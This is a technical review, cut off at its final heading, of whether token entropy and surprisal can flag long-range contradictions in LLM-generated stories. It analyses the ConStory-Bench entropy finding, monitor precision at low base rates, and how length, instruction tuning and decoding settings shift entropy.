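# Token-level uncertainty as a monitor for long-range inconsistency in language model text

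## What is an uncertainty monitor, and what counts as a long-range inconsistency?

A large language model writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Before every token, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one according to those probabilities. The probability may be almost entirely on one token or spread over dozens. An uncertainty monitor is a rule that uses this spread to flag possible errors, on the theory that errors are more likely where no token is clearly the most probable. It adds almost no computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway.

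Researchers have developed uncertainty monitors mainly to catch hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. But a long text can also contradict itself, for example when a character's eyes change colour between chapters, or when a three-day journey is later said to have taken a week. Whether token probabilities can reveal such inconsistencies depends on what the monitor measures and what counts as an inconsistency, so both need exact definitions.

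### The scores

We write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it, including the user's prompt. The next-token distribution gives the probability $P(v \mid x_{<t})$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, treat a language model simply as a function from a context to such a distribution. After the program draws a token, it adds that token to the context and the model computes a new distribution for the next position, so a 500-token answer comes with 500 distributions. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that this differs from ordinary classification, in which one distribution over a fixed set of labels covers the whole answer.

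Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is at one position, in bits:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{<t}) \,\log_2 P(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Token probability is the probability $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ of the token that actually appears. Surprisal is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, so that improbable tokens get high values:

$$s_t = -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Perplexity summarises the surprisal of a stretch of $N$ tokens in one number:

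$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t}$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from four equally likely options.

If the only possible next tokens are "blue" and "green", each with probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and whichever word appears has a surprisal of 1 bit. If "blue" has probability 0.9 and "green" 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The surprisal is then 0.15 bits if "blue" appears and 3.3 bits if "green" does, so a token can be very surprising even where the entropy is low. The program can compute the entropy before it chooses a token, but the surprisal only afterwards. Entropy is the expected surprisal of a token drawn from the model's own distribution.

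Mean entropy and mean surprisal can differ on text that the model didn't write. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models over existing English text and found that the two averages agreed closely for three of them at long context lengths. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, mean entropy was systematically lower than mean surprisal, so the model was on average more confident than its predictions warranted.

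Raw entropy values also depend on settings unrelated to the text, so a threshold that works under one set of settings may be useless under another. Some papers, including Villani and colleagues', use natural logarithms, which give values about 30% smaller than bits. The maximum entropy depends on how many candidate tokens are included. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so its entropy can reach 16.6 bits, while a calculation over the 20 most likely tokens cannot exceed 4.3 bits. Entropy also changes with temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before a token is drawn. At a common temperature of 0.7, the 0.9/0.1 choice becomes roughly 0.96/0.04 and its entropy drops from 0.47 to 0.25 bits.

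### From a score to an alarm

A monitor consists of a score for each token, a way to aggregate the scores over a span such as a sentence, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm.

The way a monitor combines token entropies into a sentence score can reverse which of two sentences it ranks as more suspicious. If a sentence has 20 tokens, of which 19 have an entropy of 0.2 bits and one, the colour word, has 3 bits, its mean entropy is 0.34 bits. A monitor that uses the mean will rank this sentence as less suspicious than one with 0.5 bits at every token, while a monitor that uses the maximum will rank it as much more suspicious. But the maximum can also be high in a consistent passage, because a long span almost always contains some position with many good continuations.

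Villani and colleagues combine an output's mean and maximum token entropy into one score. They first collect reference token entropies from outputs that contain no hallucination. For a new output, they compute the share of reference entropies below its mean entropy and the share below its maximum. The score is the geometric mean of these two shares, and they classify the output as a hallucination if its score exceeds the threshold.

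Another option is to average over selected tokens only. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes several studies in which a model's perplexity over long texts failed to track how well the model understood them. A variant that counts only the tokens whose prediction depends on the context did track it. Those studies compare whole models, but the result probably also applies to finding an error in one text, because a few informative tokens can have little effect on an average over thousands of uninformative ones.

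All of these signals are local: each is computed from the distributions at one position or over one span, and none compares the claims in two passages. The word "global" can mislead here, because two papers use it for quantities that don't compare passages either. In *GUARD* (2025), a method for choosing tokens during generation, "global entropy" is a weighted average of the entropies at each step. In *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026), the global signal describes the geometry of the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes before each prediction.

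### How to tell whether a monitor works

Suppose someone has marked whether each sentence of a text contains an error. Recall is the share of sentences with errors that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of sentences without errors that the monitor flags, and the base rate is the share of all sentences that contain errors.

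Contradictions are rare, so the base rate strongly affects a monitor's precision. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long machine-written stories, reports about two consistency errors per 10,000 words for Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. At 15 words a sentence, that is two errors in about 670 sentences. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, which would be respectable in many settings, would catch 1.6 of them on average and wrongly flag 67 consistent sentences. Its precision would be about 2%. The best model in the benchmark made roughly one error per 88,000 words, so the same monitor would raise more than 700 false alarms for each error it caught. The benchmark's automatic checker misses some errors, so the true rates are probably higher, but precision would still be low if they were doubled.

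All the measures so far except the base rate change with the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-error, with ties counting half. Suppose two errors score 1.4 and 0.6, and three sentences without errors score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The error has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kang and colleagues note that the field generally prefers measures of this kind because thresholds are hard to compare between methods. However, AUROC does not reflect the base rate, so the monitor in the example above would have the same AUROC whether 2% or 90% of its alarms were genuine.

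### An error that lies between passages

A long-range inconsistency is a conflict between distant parts of one output, or between the output and a constraint it must satisfy throughout. The gap is the distance between the passage that establishes a fact and the passage that contradicts it.

One story in Li and colleagues' benchmark contains a simple example. In paragraph 6, a character named Dorian has "blue eyes blazing with barely restrained fury". In paragraph 17, another character, Kael, meets the gaze of his twin, and the narrator mentions "their matching emerald eyes". Each sentence is fine by itself. They conflict because Dorian is Kael's twin, which the reader has to know already, since the second sentence doesn't name him. Another passage could also resolve the conflict, for instance by revealing that Dorian's eyes change colour with his magic. Li and colleagues concede that their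 yes-or-no labels cannot distinguish a deliberate twist from a mistake.

Their benchmark divides consistency errors into 19 subtypes. Five broader kinds cover most of what matters over long distances:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradicted detail | Dorian's eyes are blue, then emerald. |
| Timeline conflict | A box of donated books has a label from 1983, but a character remembers the donation from her middle-school years in the late 1970s. |
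| Broken rule | One major spell exhausts any caster; six chapters later a character casts three with ease. |
| Dropped commitment | The story promises a confrontation that never takes place. |
| Violated total | A captain leads forty soldiers, and the losses in successive battles add up to fifty-five. |

The timeline conflict comes from a generated story, and the broken rule comes from an example in the instructions Li and colleagues gave their checker. The examples differ in where a monitor could look. A contradicted detail has a specific word that clashes with an earlier one, but a dropped commitment has no such word because the fault is an omission. In the violated total, every casualty figure may be plausible and only the sum is wrong. Slips of narrative perspective mostly fall outside the definition, because their average gap in Li and colleagues' data was under 5% of the story's length,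 compared with 31% for contradictions about geography.

Long-range inconsistency is easy to confuse with factual error, which is a conflict between the text and the world. A story that changes the colour of Dorian's eyes is inconsistent, but no fact about the world determines which colour is right. A biography that gives the same wrong birth year on every page is false but consistent. Kang and colleagues similarly distinguish factual hallucinations from failures of faithfulness, in which an output departs from its instructions, its context or its own reasoning. Long-range inconsistency is a failure of faithfulness under this distinction.

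Long-range inconsistency is also distinct from disagreement between several answers to the same prompt. Many detectors sample several answers and measure how much they differ. Semantic entropy, for example, does this by grouping the answers by meaning. A model asked for ten stories about twins may well produce ten different eye colours, each consistent within its own story. Conversely, ten continuations from the end of paragraph 16 could all use "emerald" and all contradict paragraph 6.

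### Local readout, full context

A token-level monitor may be able to detect conflicts between distant passages, even though it reads one position at a time and never compares passages. The distribution at each position depends on all the earlier text that fits in the model's context window, so paragraph 6 is part of the input when the model computes the probabilities for paragraph 17. If paragraph 6 still has enough influence there, a conflict with it could show up in the entropy or the surprisal. Any claim that the monitor misses such conflicts therefore has to be demonstrated case by case.

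There is good evidence that distant text influences a model's predictions. Scheibner and colleagues measured surprisal as they gave their models more of the preceding text. On web pages, it kept falling up to about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. Entropy fell too. Part of the decline came from a growing group of tokens that the models could predict almost with certainty once they had seen enough text.

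Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, studied individual tokens in six books, using three models of six or seven billion parameters. For one of the models, Yi-6B, doubling the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens made 52.6% of tokens more probable and 43.7% less probable. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 still changed the probability of about three quarters of tokens. Nouns and adjectives, which include words for eye colour, gained the most probability, and the first token of a word usually gained more than the rest.

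None of this shows that the influence carries particular facts. The net effect is small. Yi-6B's perplexity fell only from 2.105 to 2.015 as its context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Scheibner and colleagues consider the alternative that more text mainly helps the model identify some property shared by the whole document, although they add that the remaining unpredictability would then have to be very low. A better guess at the genre, for example, would not help the model describe Dorian's eyes consistently. Hu and colleagues also found that longer contexts sharpened the distributions whether or not the top candidate was correct, so distant text can lower the entropy at a token that is wrong.

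What a monitor detects depends on how heavily the model weighs the earlier description, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the sentence in paragraph 17 has reached "their matching", and only "blue" and "emerald" can come next. If paragraph 6 weighs heavily, "blue" might have a probability of 0.95. The entropy is then 0.29 bits, and "emerald", if sampled, has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. If paragraph 6 and the more recent text favor opposite words equally, each word has a probability of 0.5, and entropy and surprisal are both 1 bit. If paragraph 6 has almost no weight and "emerald" has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is again 0.29 bits, but the surprisal of "emerald" is only 0.07 bits. An entropy monitor would therefore respond most strongly to the even split and give the same reading in the other two cases. A surprisal monitor would easily catch "emerald" in the first case but miss it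 in the third.

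## Do contradictions in long stories coincide with higher token entropy?

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues' benchmark, ConStory-Bench, the source of the story of Dorian and his twin. They had language models write thousands of long stories, used an automatic checker to find contradictions, and compared the token entropy of the erroneous passages with that of the stories as a whole. The erroneous passages had higher entropy in both models they examined, so they recommend entropy as an early warning. The difference is probably real but small, and a monitor that relied on it would raise far more false alarms than true ones.

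### How the benchmark finds errors

Li and colleagues collected stories from seven public datasets and had o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, turn each one into a writing prompt. After removing duplicates and poor prompts, they had 2,000. The task is to write a story from a minimal setup in 751 of them, continue an opening in 432, expand an outline in 422, and connect a given beginning to a given ending in 395. One prompt is for a story about a dog with pancreatitis who has to give up table scraps. The target length is 8,000 to 10,000 words per story.

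ConStory-Checker also runs on o4-mini and works in four stages. It first searches the story for passages that might be part of a contradiction, with a separate prompt for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characters, world-building, factual details, and narrative style. It then compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records the two quotations, their positions, an explanation, and one of the 19 subtypes. The last stage puts these records into a standard format.

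To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a larger model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions, 200 in each category. The checker reported 622 errors, of which 550 matched planted ones, for a precision of 88.4% and a recall of 55.0%. Recall was highest for factual details (62.5%) and lowest for narrative style (35%).

Two professional web novelists did much worse on the same stories. The paper's text reports that they found 171 of the 1,000 errors (17.1%), while its table gives an average of 138.5 (13.9%). The 171 may be the better annotator's count, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Either way, the novelists are a weak standard of comparison, because they received one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. If each of them worked eight hours a day, they had less than five minutes per story.

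The checker's precision is probably below 0.884 on ordinary stories, because each test story contained five planted errors. In the test, 72 reports matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. The checker reported only about 0.6 errors per story for Qwen3-30B, one of the two models in the entropy analysis, so more than half of those would be false if false reports were as frequent as in the test. The real share is likely lower. Some of the 72 may be genuine contradictions that the story-writing model added by accident, and false reports can't be that frequent everywhere, since the checker reported just 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5. Still, an unknown share of the reported errors whose entropy Li and colleagues measured may be false.

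### How many errors, and how far apart

Li and colleagues report error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over a model's stories. It varies about thirtyfold between systems:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average story length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.685 | 4,919 |
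| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 2.130 | 2,968 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 |

Contradicted details and timeline conflicts were the most common errors. Most models made more errors when inventing a story from a minimal setup than in the other three tasks. For Qwen3-30B, the error density was 2.58 in that task and 1.67 when the prompt supplied both the beginning and the ending.

Many models wrote much less than the prompts asked for. A model that stops early can look more consistent than it would at full length, so *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a story-writing system and evaluates it with the same checker, considers density together with length. The entropy result also comes from stories shorter than the 8,000 to 10,000 words in the benchmark's description. Its two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, averaged about 5,000 and 3,000 words.

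The distance between the two passages depends on the type of error. As a share of story length, the average gap is:

| Error type | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% |
| Dates and seasons | 29.7% |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% |
| Quantities | 23.8% |
| Rules of the fictional world | 23.4% |
| Names | 23.3% |
| Narrative perspective | 4.7% |

In a 3,000-word story, 31% is about 900 words. Most of these errors are therefore meaningfully long-range, but the distances are short compared with the context current models can process.

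In a good number of the geographical contradictions, the passage labelled as the contradiction must come before the one labelled as the original fact. The fact appears on average 20.4% of the way through the story and the contradiction at 39.2%, a difference of 18.8 points. The average gap, which ignores direction, is 31.0 points, but it would equal 18.8 if the fact always came first. A monitor that reads the text from start to finish can respond to a conflict only at the later passage. If the entropy analysis used the passages labelled as contradictions, it probably measured some pairs at the earlier passage, before there was a conflict to respond to.

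### The entropy result

Li and colleagues chose the two Qwen3 models because they are openly available, made enough errors to study, and were small enough that computing entropy over long texts was affordable. They averaged token entropy over error passages and over whole texts, and did the same for token probability and perplexity:

| Model and measure | Whole text | Error passages | Difference |
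|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, entropy (bits) | 1.1438 | 1.2814 | +12.03% |
| Qwen3-4B, entropy (bits) | 1.0734 | 1.2799 | +19.24% |
| Qwen3-30B, token probability | 0.6895 | 0.6522 | −5.41% |
| Qwen3-4B, token probability | 0.7097 | 0.6530 | −7.99% |
| Qwen3-30B, perplexity | 1.8875 | 1.9354 | +2.54% |
| Qwen3-4B, perplexity | 1.8566 | 1.9596 | +5.55% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly" and more often chooses wrongly when it is more uncertain. They argue that entropy can therefore serve as an early warning, and that the system should stop and check its work when local entropy rises above a threshold. They repeat the claim on the project's website, and the published abstract of July 2026 still lists higher entropy among the main findings.

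There is a good case for this recommendation. The entropy takes almost no computation, and both models show the same pattern on all three measures. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. If Li and colleagues used every error that the checker reported in about 2,000 stories, Qwen3-30B alone supplied over 1,200 passages. Even if passage averages varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the standard error of their mean would be under 0.01 bits, far smaller than the difference of 0.138 bits.

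The averages may also understate the signal, since a mean can hide a peak at a single word. In a passage of 20 tokens, an average excess of 0.138 bits per token adds up to 2.8 bits. If all of it fell on the word "emerald", a monitor based on single peaks could do much better than one based on averages. The alarm also doesn't have to be right very often, because it would only be used to choose where to run a check that needs more compute. Even a weak signal can be useful for that if the check is reliable.

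### What the averages leave open

Li and colleagues call the difference significant, but they report no test and, more importantly, no measure of spread. They also give no AUROC, threshold or false-alarm rate, although their recommendation depends on a threshold. We can't tell from two averages how many error passages have unusual entropy. If 85% of them had the same entropy as the rest of the text and the other 15% were 0.92 bits higher, the average difference would still be 0.138 bits, but the model would "err unknowingly" most of the time.

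The paper doesn't break the result down by gap either, so it pools errors that span a third of the story with slips of perspective inside one paragraph. The local slips probably don't explain the whole difference. Errors of narrative style, the category that includes perspective, make up less than a fifth of the total for every system in the main results table. That table omits the two models in the entropy analysis, but if their share was similar, style errors would need an excess of about 0.7 bits or more to produce the difference by themselves. Long-range errors therefore probably have somewhat higher entropy on average. It is unknown whether the excess shrinks as the gap grows, which matters most for a monitor of long-range inconsistency.

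The paper also never defines "error content", so it is unclear which tokens count. The term could mean the sentence that contradicts an earlier one, both quotations in the pair, or a longer passage around them. If it includes the earlier quotation, half of the measured text precedes the conflict.

Qwen3-30B averages 0.6 errors per story, so at least 40% of its stories contain none. If the whole-text baseline includes those stories, part of the entropy difference could come from differences between stories. For example, prompts with a minimal setup lead to more errors, and they may also raise entropy throughout the story because they constrain the text less. Such differences would not help a monitor find the sentence with the error within a story. Entropy also varies within a story by position and word type, and the comparison controls for neither.

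The measurements also don't support the word "early". Li and colleagues measured entropy inside the erroneous passages and didn't examine the sentences before them. There is no evidence that entropy rises before a contradiction. A program could still use high entropy inside a passage as a cue to rewrite the sentence before the story continues. It could even act before choosing a token, since entropy is available at that point.

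Finally, Li and colleagues computed the entropies over only the 20 most likely tokens, not the model's full distribution. They list the sampling settings as temperature 0.7, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Top-p sampling at this setting keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The paper doesn't specify whether the entropies reflect all of these settings, but they seem not to. When a program samples a long text from a distribution, the average entropy and average surprisal should be nearly equal. For Qwen3-30B, the average entropy is 1.14 bits, but a perplexity of 1.89 implies an average surprisal of at most 0.92 bits. The program therefore probably drew the tokens from a sharper distribution than the one whose entropy the paper reports.

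The settings could also affect which contradictions occur at all. Suppose the model has to choose between two words, and the program applies the temperature first and the top-p limit second, as is common. The program can then never choose a word with a probability below about 11%. In the earlier example, where the model strongly favoured "blue" and gave "emerald" a probability of 5%, the contradiction could not occur. If Li and colleagues generated their stories this way, the contradictions in them are mostly ones to which the model gave a substantial probability, which are the hardest to detect by surprisal. A program with looser settings might produce a different mixture.

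### From a difference in means to an AUROC

The missing AUROC can be estimated with two assumptions. Suppose that the mean entropies of sentences follow a normal distribution, and that sentences with and without errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. If their averages differ by $\Delta$, the difference between a random error sentence and a random consistent one is also normal, with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

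$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The paper gives $\Delta$ but not $\sigma$, so we have to guess. A value of 0.3 bits seems reasonable. If single token entropies had a standard deviation of 1.3 bits and were independent, the mean of 20 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.29. Neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which would make it larger. The table shows how much the answer depends on the guess:

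| Assumed standard deviation | AUROC, Qwen3-30B ($\Delta$ = 0.138) | AUROC, Qwen3-4B ($\Delta$ = 0.207) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bits | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 bits | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 bits | 0.58 | 0.61 |

With 0.3 bits, the monitor would do only modestly better than chance on Qwen3-30B's stories. This estimate is for a monitor that averages entropy over sentences. One that used peak entropy could do better or worse, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

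### What the alarm would catch

A typical Qwen3-30B story has 2,968 words, or about 200 sentences of 15 words. At 2.13 errors per 10,000 words, it contains about 0.6 errors. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the rate is an average of each story's error density, and a single error in a short story produces a high density. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 0.46 errors per story, while Li and colleagues counted 0.37.

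Under the assumptions above, if we set the threshold so that 10% of consistent sentences trigger the alarm, it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average consistent sentence. The average error sentence is only 0.46 standard deviations above the average consistent sentence, so the monitor catches about 20% of errors. It raises an average of 20 false alarms and 0.13 true ones per story, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

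A stricter threshold barely helps. If only 1% of consistent sentences trigger the alarm, there are two false alarms per story, but recall falls to 3% and precision is still about 1%. Qwen3-4B has a larger entropy difference and more errors per story, but its stories are longer. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor would catch 28% of Qwen3-4B's errors, and again fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

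Entropy could still help decide where to look. Checking a random 10% of sentences would find 10% of the errors, and entropy finds roughly twice as many. But a reviewer would have to compare each of the 20 flagged sentences with the entire story before it, and would still miss 80% of the errors. ConStory-Checker, which searches the whole story with five prompts, found 55% of the planted errors. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but entropy would still need to predict errors much better than these averages suggest to save much checking.

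### Newer models and other judges

The calculation depends on the error density, and recent work suggests the published densities are too low for some purposes. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, point out that the benchmark's released code counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur at least once in a story, so three separate mistakes about eye colour would count as one error. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which uses the official checker to evaluate a memory system for long-form writing, defines the density the same way.

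Wan and Chen reused 100 of the prompts with two newer models and counted both error subtypes and separate contradictions, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. When the models wrote a story of about 10,000 words in one go, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 6.2 subtypes and 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words, and GPT-5.6 Luna had 5.4 and 8.0. These densities are far higher than those Li and colleagues found for most older models. *MUSE* (2026), which describes another story-writing system, reports much lower densities for models writing without a special system. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 38 prompts, the densities were 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.199 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.193 for GPT-5.4 and 0.067 for GPT-5.5.

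GPT-5.6 Luna is unlikely to be 80 times less consistent than GPT-5.5, so most of this disagreement probably comes from the judges and their instructions. Wan and Chen show directly how sensitive the count is. They rewrote the instructions so that the judge reports only errors after a marker in the text, then ran them on 20 stories, once without any marker and once with every chapter marked. Marking every chapter nearly tripled the number of reports and raised the judge's coverage of the confirmed errors from about 38% to 91%. Manual review found about the same precision in both runs. The 38% isn't an estimate of the original checker's coverage, because the rewritten instructions made no sense without a marker. But the result shows that a judge can miss most of the errors in a story without being any less precise.

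A higher density of contradictions would improve the monitor's precision, but it would still be too low. At 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words, a 200-sentence story would contain about 2.8. With the same recall and false-alarm rate as before, about 3% of alarms would be correct. At the density *MUSE* reports for GPT-5.5, about one error per 150,000 words, the monitor would raise around 5,000 false alarms for every error it caught.

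Both calculations depend on the entropy difference being as large in newer models as in Qwen3-30B, which nobody appears to have tested. Wan and Chen count errors but don't measure entropy, and neither does *MUSE*. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison on any model. The difference could be larger in models that rarely contradict themselves if their remaining errors occur only where entropy is very high, or smaller if those errors occur mostly where entropy is low.

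## What else raises or lowers token entropy over a long output?

Token entropy over a long output also depends on many things unrelated to consistency, including how much text the model has already written, its training, the sampling settings, and the subject of the current sentence. A monitor that flags high entropy will give false alarms when these factors raise entropy in consistent passages, and will miss contradictions when they lower it. Some of these effects are several times larger than the 0.14 and 0.21 bits by which entropy in error passages exceeded the average in Li and colleagues' stories.

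### Length

On human-written text, a longer context lowers entropy, as Scheibner and colleagues found. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, define a model's memory in terms of this effect. They take the average entropy of a prediction based on only the last $\tau$ words and subtract the average entropy of a prediction based on all the preceding text:

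$$I_\tau = H(\hat{W}_t \mid W_{t-\tau:t-1}) - H(\hat{W}_t \mid W_{<t})$$

Here $\hat{W}_t$ is the model's prediction for the word at position $t$. The difference is the mutual information between that prediction and the words more than $\tau$ positions back, given the more recent ones. It is zero if the distant text does not affect the prediction.

Braverman and colleagues could estimate only an upper bound, because the exact value requires averaging over all the earlier texts that could have preceded the same recent words. For an LSTM, an older type of neural network, the bound was 0.89 bits at a gap of 5 words and 0.31 bits at 30. Thirty words is about two sentences, so we can learn little from these values about contradictions several pages apart. The measure is also an average, so a low value doesn't rule out a strong effect on a few words, such as those for eye colour.

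When a model continues its own text, entropy can rise instead. Braverman and colleagues compared the perplexity of four models on human text with their perplexity on text they had generated. For OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on generated text, a rise from 4.57 to 5.94 bits. The other three models showed increases of between 0.3 and 0.7 bits.

This drift is a failure of entropy calibration. A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy over its own text matches its log loss on human text, which is the average surprisal it assigns to what people actually wrote. With $s_t$ for surprisal, as before, the condition for texts of $T$ tokens is:

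$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\text{model text}}[s_t] \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[s_t]$$

The left side is the model's average token entropy, since entropy is expected surprisal. The model's text tends to be incoherent if this is larger than the right side and repetitive if it is smaller. The usual explanation for drift is that errors accumulate because the model learns to predict the next token of human text but has to continue from its own slightly flawed text. Even a model that is very accurate one token at a time can drift far over many tokens.

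In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) asked whether larger models drift less. They tested four model families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with models ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a human-written Wikipedia passage, story or computer program and continued it, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. For each model and dataset pair, they averaged across 5,000 samples and compared the entropy at each step with the log loss on the original text.

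Log loss stayed constant or fell slightly over the human texts, while entropy kept rising over the generated ones. On Wikipedia passages and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to calibration error as a function of model size and found an exponent of around −0.05 for the two text datasets, so a model ten times as large would have only about 11% less calibration error. The exponent for code was around −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the error. Newer model families did somewhat better on text, with exponents of about −0.13, while older ones showed no improvement with size.

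They explain the difference between text and code with a simple model of rare tokens. Suppose that a token the model saw only once in training derails everything it writes afterwards. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the probability of producing such a token after training on $m$ tokens scales as:

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is zero and more data doesn't help, because there are always new rare tokens. For $\alpha = 1.5$, the exponent is −1/3. The measured $\alpha$ was 0.92 for Wikipedia, 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for code. These values fit the observed pattern, but three datasets are not enough to establish the explanation.

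Even a modest drift in entropy would make a fixed threshold unreliable. The previous section assumed a standard deviation of 0.3 bits between sentences and a threshold that 10% of consistent sentences exceed. If entropy rose by 0.3 bits over a story, the same threshold would flag 39% of the consistent sentences near the end. If it fell by 0.3 bits, the threshold would flag only 1% of them, but it would catch only 3% of Qwen3-30B's errors, down from about 20%.

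It isn't clear whether entropy should rise or fall over a long output. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) generated 100 outputs of up to 4,000 tokens for each of 100 prompts per task. They found that the running average of entropy fell with position in base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The sampling method could explain why this conflicts with Cao and colleagues' result. Cao and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary, while Cheng and colleagues sampled from the 100 most likely tokens, which excludes most of the rare tokens that supposedly cause the drift.

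Average entropy may also fall with position because of how Cheng and colleagues computed it. At each position, they averaged only the outputs that had not yet ended. Among base-model stories written for the same prompt, longer ones had lower entropy per token (correlations between −0.17 and −0.27). So the average could fall because the high-entropy outputs stopped earlier, even if entropy stayed constant within every output.

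### Training and decoding

Most of the models people use for writing are not base models. Their developers have trained them further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. This lowers entropy considerably. The table gives average token entropy in bits, calculated from the perplexities that Cheng and colleagues report:

| Model | Stories, base | Stories, instruction-tuned | Code, base | Code, instruction-tuned |
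|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.84 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.00 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 0.06 |

Instruction tuning lowered average token entropy in stories by 0.65 to 1.85 bits. The type of text matters about as much. The tuned version of Gemma had about twenty times as much entropy per token in stories as in code, so its code would rarely exceed a threshold suited to its stories. The same problem could arise within a long document that mixes prose and code.

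*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base and tuned Llama models on reasoning, news and creative writing. It uses the branching factor, which is the exponential of average entropy and roughly the number of plausible next tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a later account of the same work, describes tuning as concentrating probability early in the output and step-by-step reasoning as extending that effect to later positions. If so, tuning changes the shape of a model's entropy trace as well as its height, so subtracting a constant would not make the traces of tuned and base models comparable.

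Tuning can also lower entropy too far. Cao and colleagues found that it reduced entropy but increased log loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models had entropy that was too low for their log loss. The relationship with size did not hold in every model family. Where it does hold, an entropy monitor could work worse on a larger model, because a model with overly sharp distributions can write a wrong word where entropy is almost zero.

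On the other hand, tuning might make the remaining entropy more informative. Cheng and colleagues found that differences in meaning among outputs for the same prompt were nearly three times as sensitive to entropy in tuned models as in base models. Less of a tuned model's entropy may come from choices between synonyms, which would reduce the noise for a monitor. But a monitor that tracks differences in meaning would mostly flag free choices of plot, which aren't errors.

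Decoding settings affect both the measured entropy and the generated text. Suppose the next word is "blue" with probability 0.90, "grey" with 0.06 and "emerald" with 0.04. The entropy is 0.57 bits. Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes "emerald", which lowers the entropy to 0.34 bits. If "blue" had a probability of 0.95 or more, it would be the only word left and the entropy would be zero. A monitor that uses the distribution after truncation therefore can't distinguish a top probability of 95% from one of 99.99%.

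Reading the full distribution avoids this problem, but the settings still affect the text itself. If a program never picks unlikely words, the model has a different context to continue, so the entropy trace is different too. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced the excess entropy of base models, and that the temperature at which it disappeared was similar for models of different sizes. Lowering the temperature also raised the log loss. They prove that a procedure could in theory remove the excess without raising the log loss, but it isn't practical because it would need a separate predictor of future entropy for each step and each candidate token.

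### Free choices

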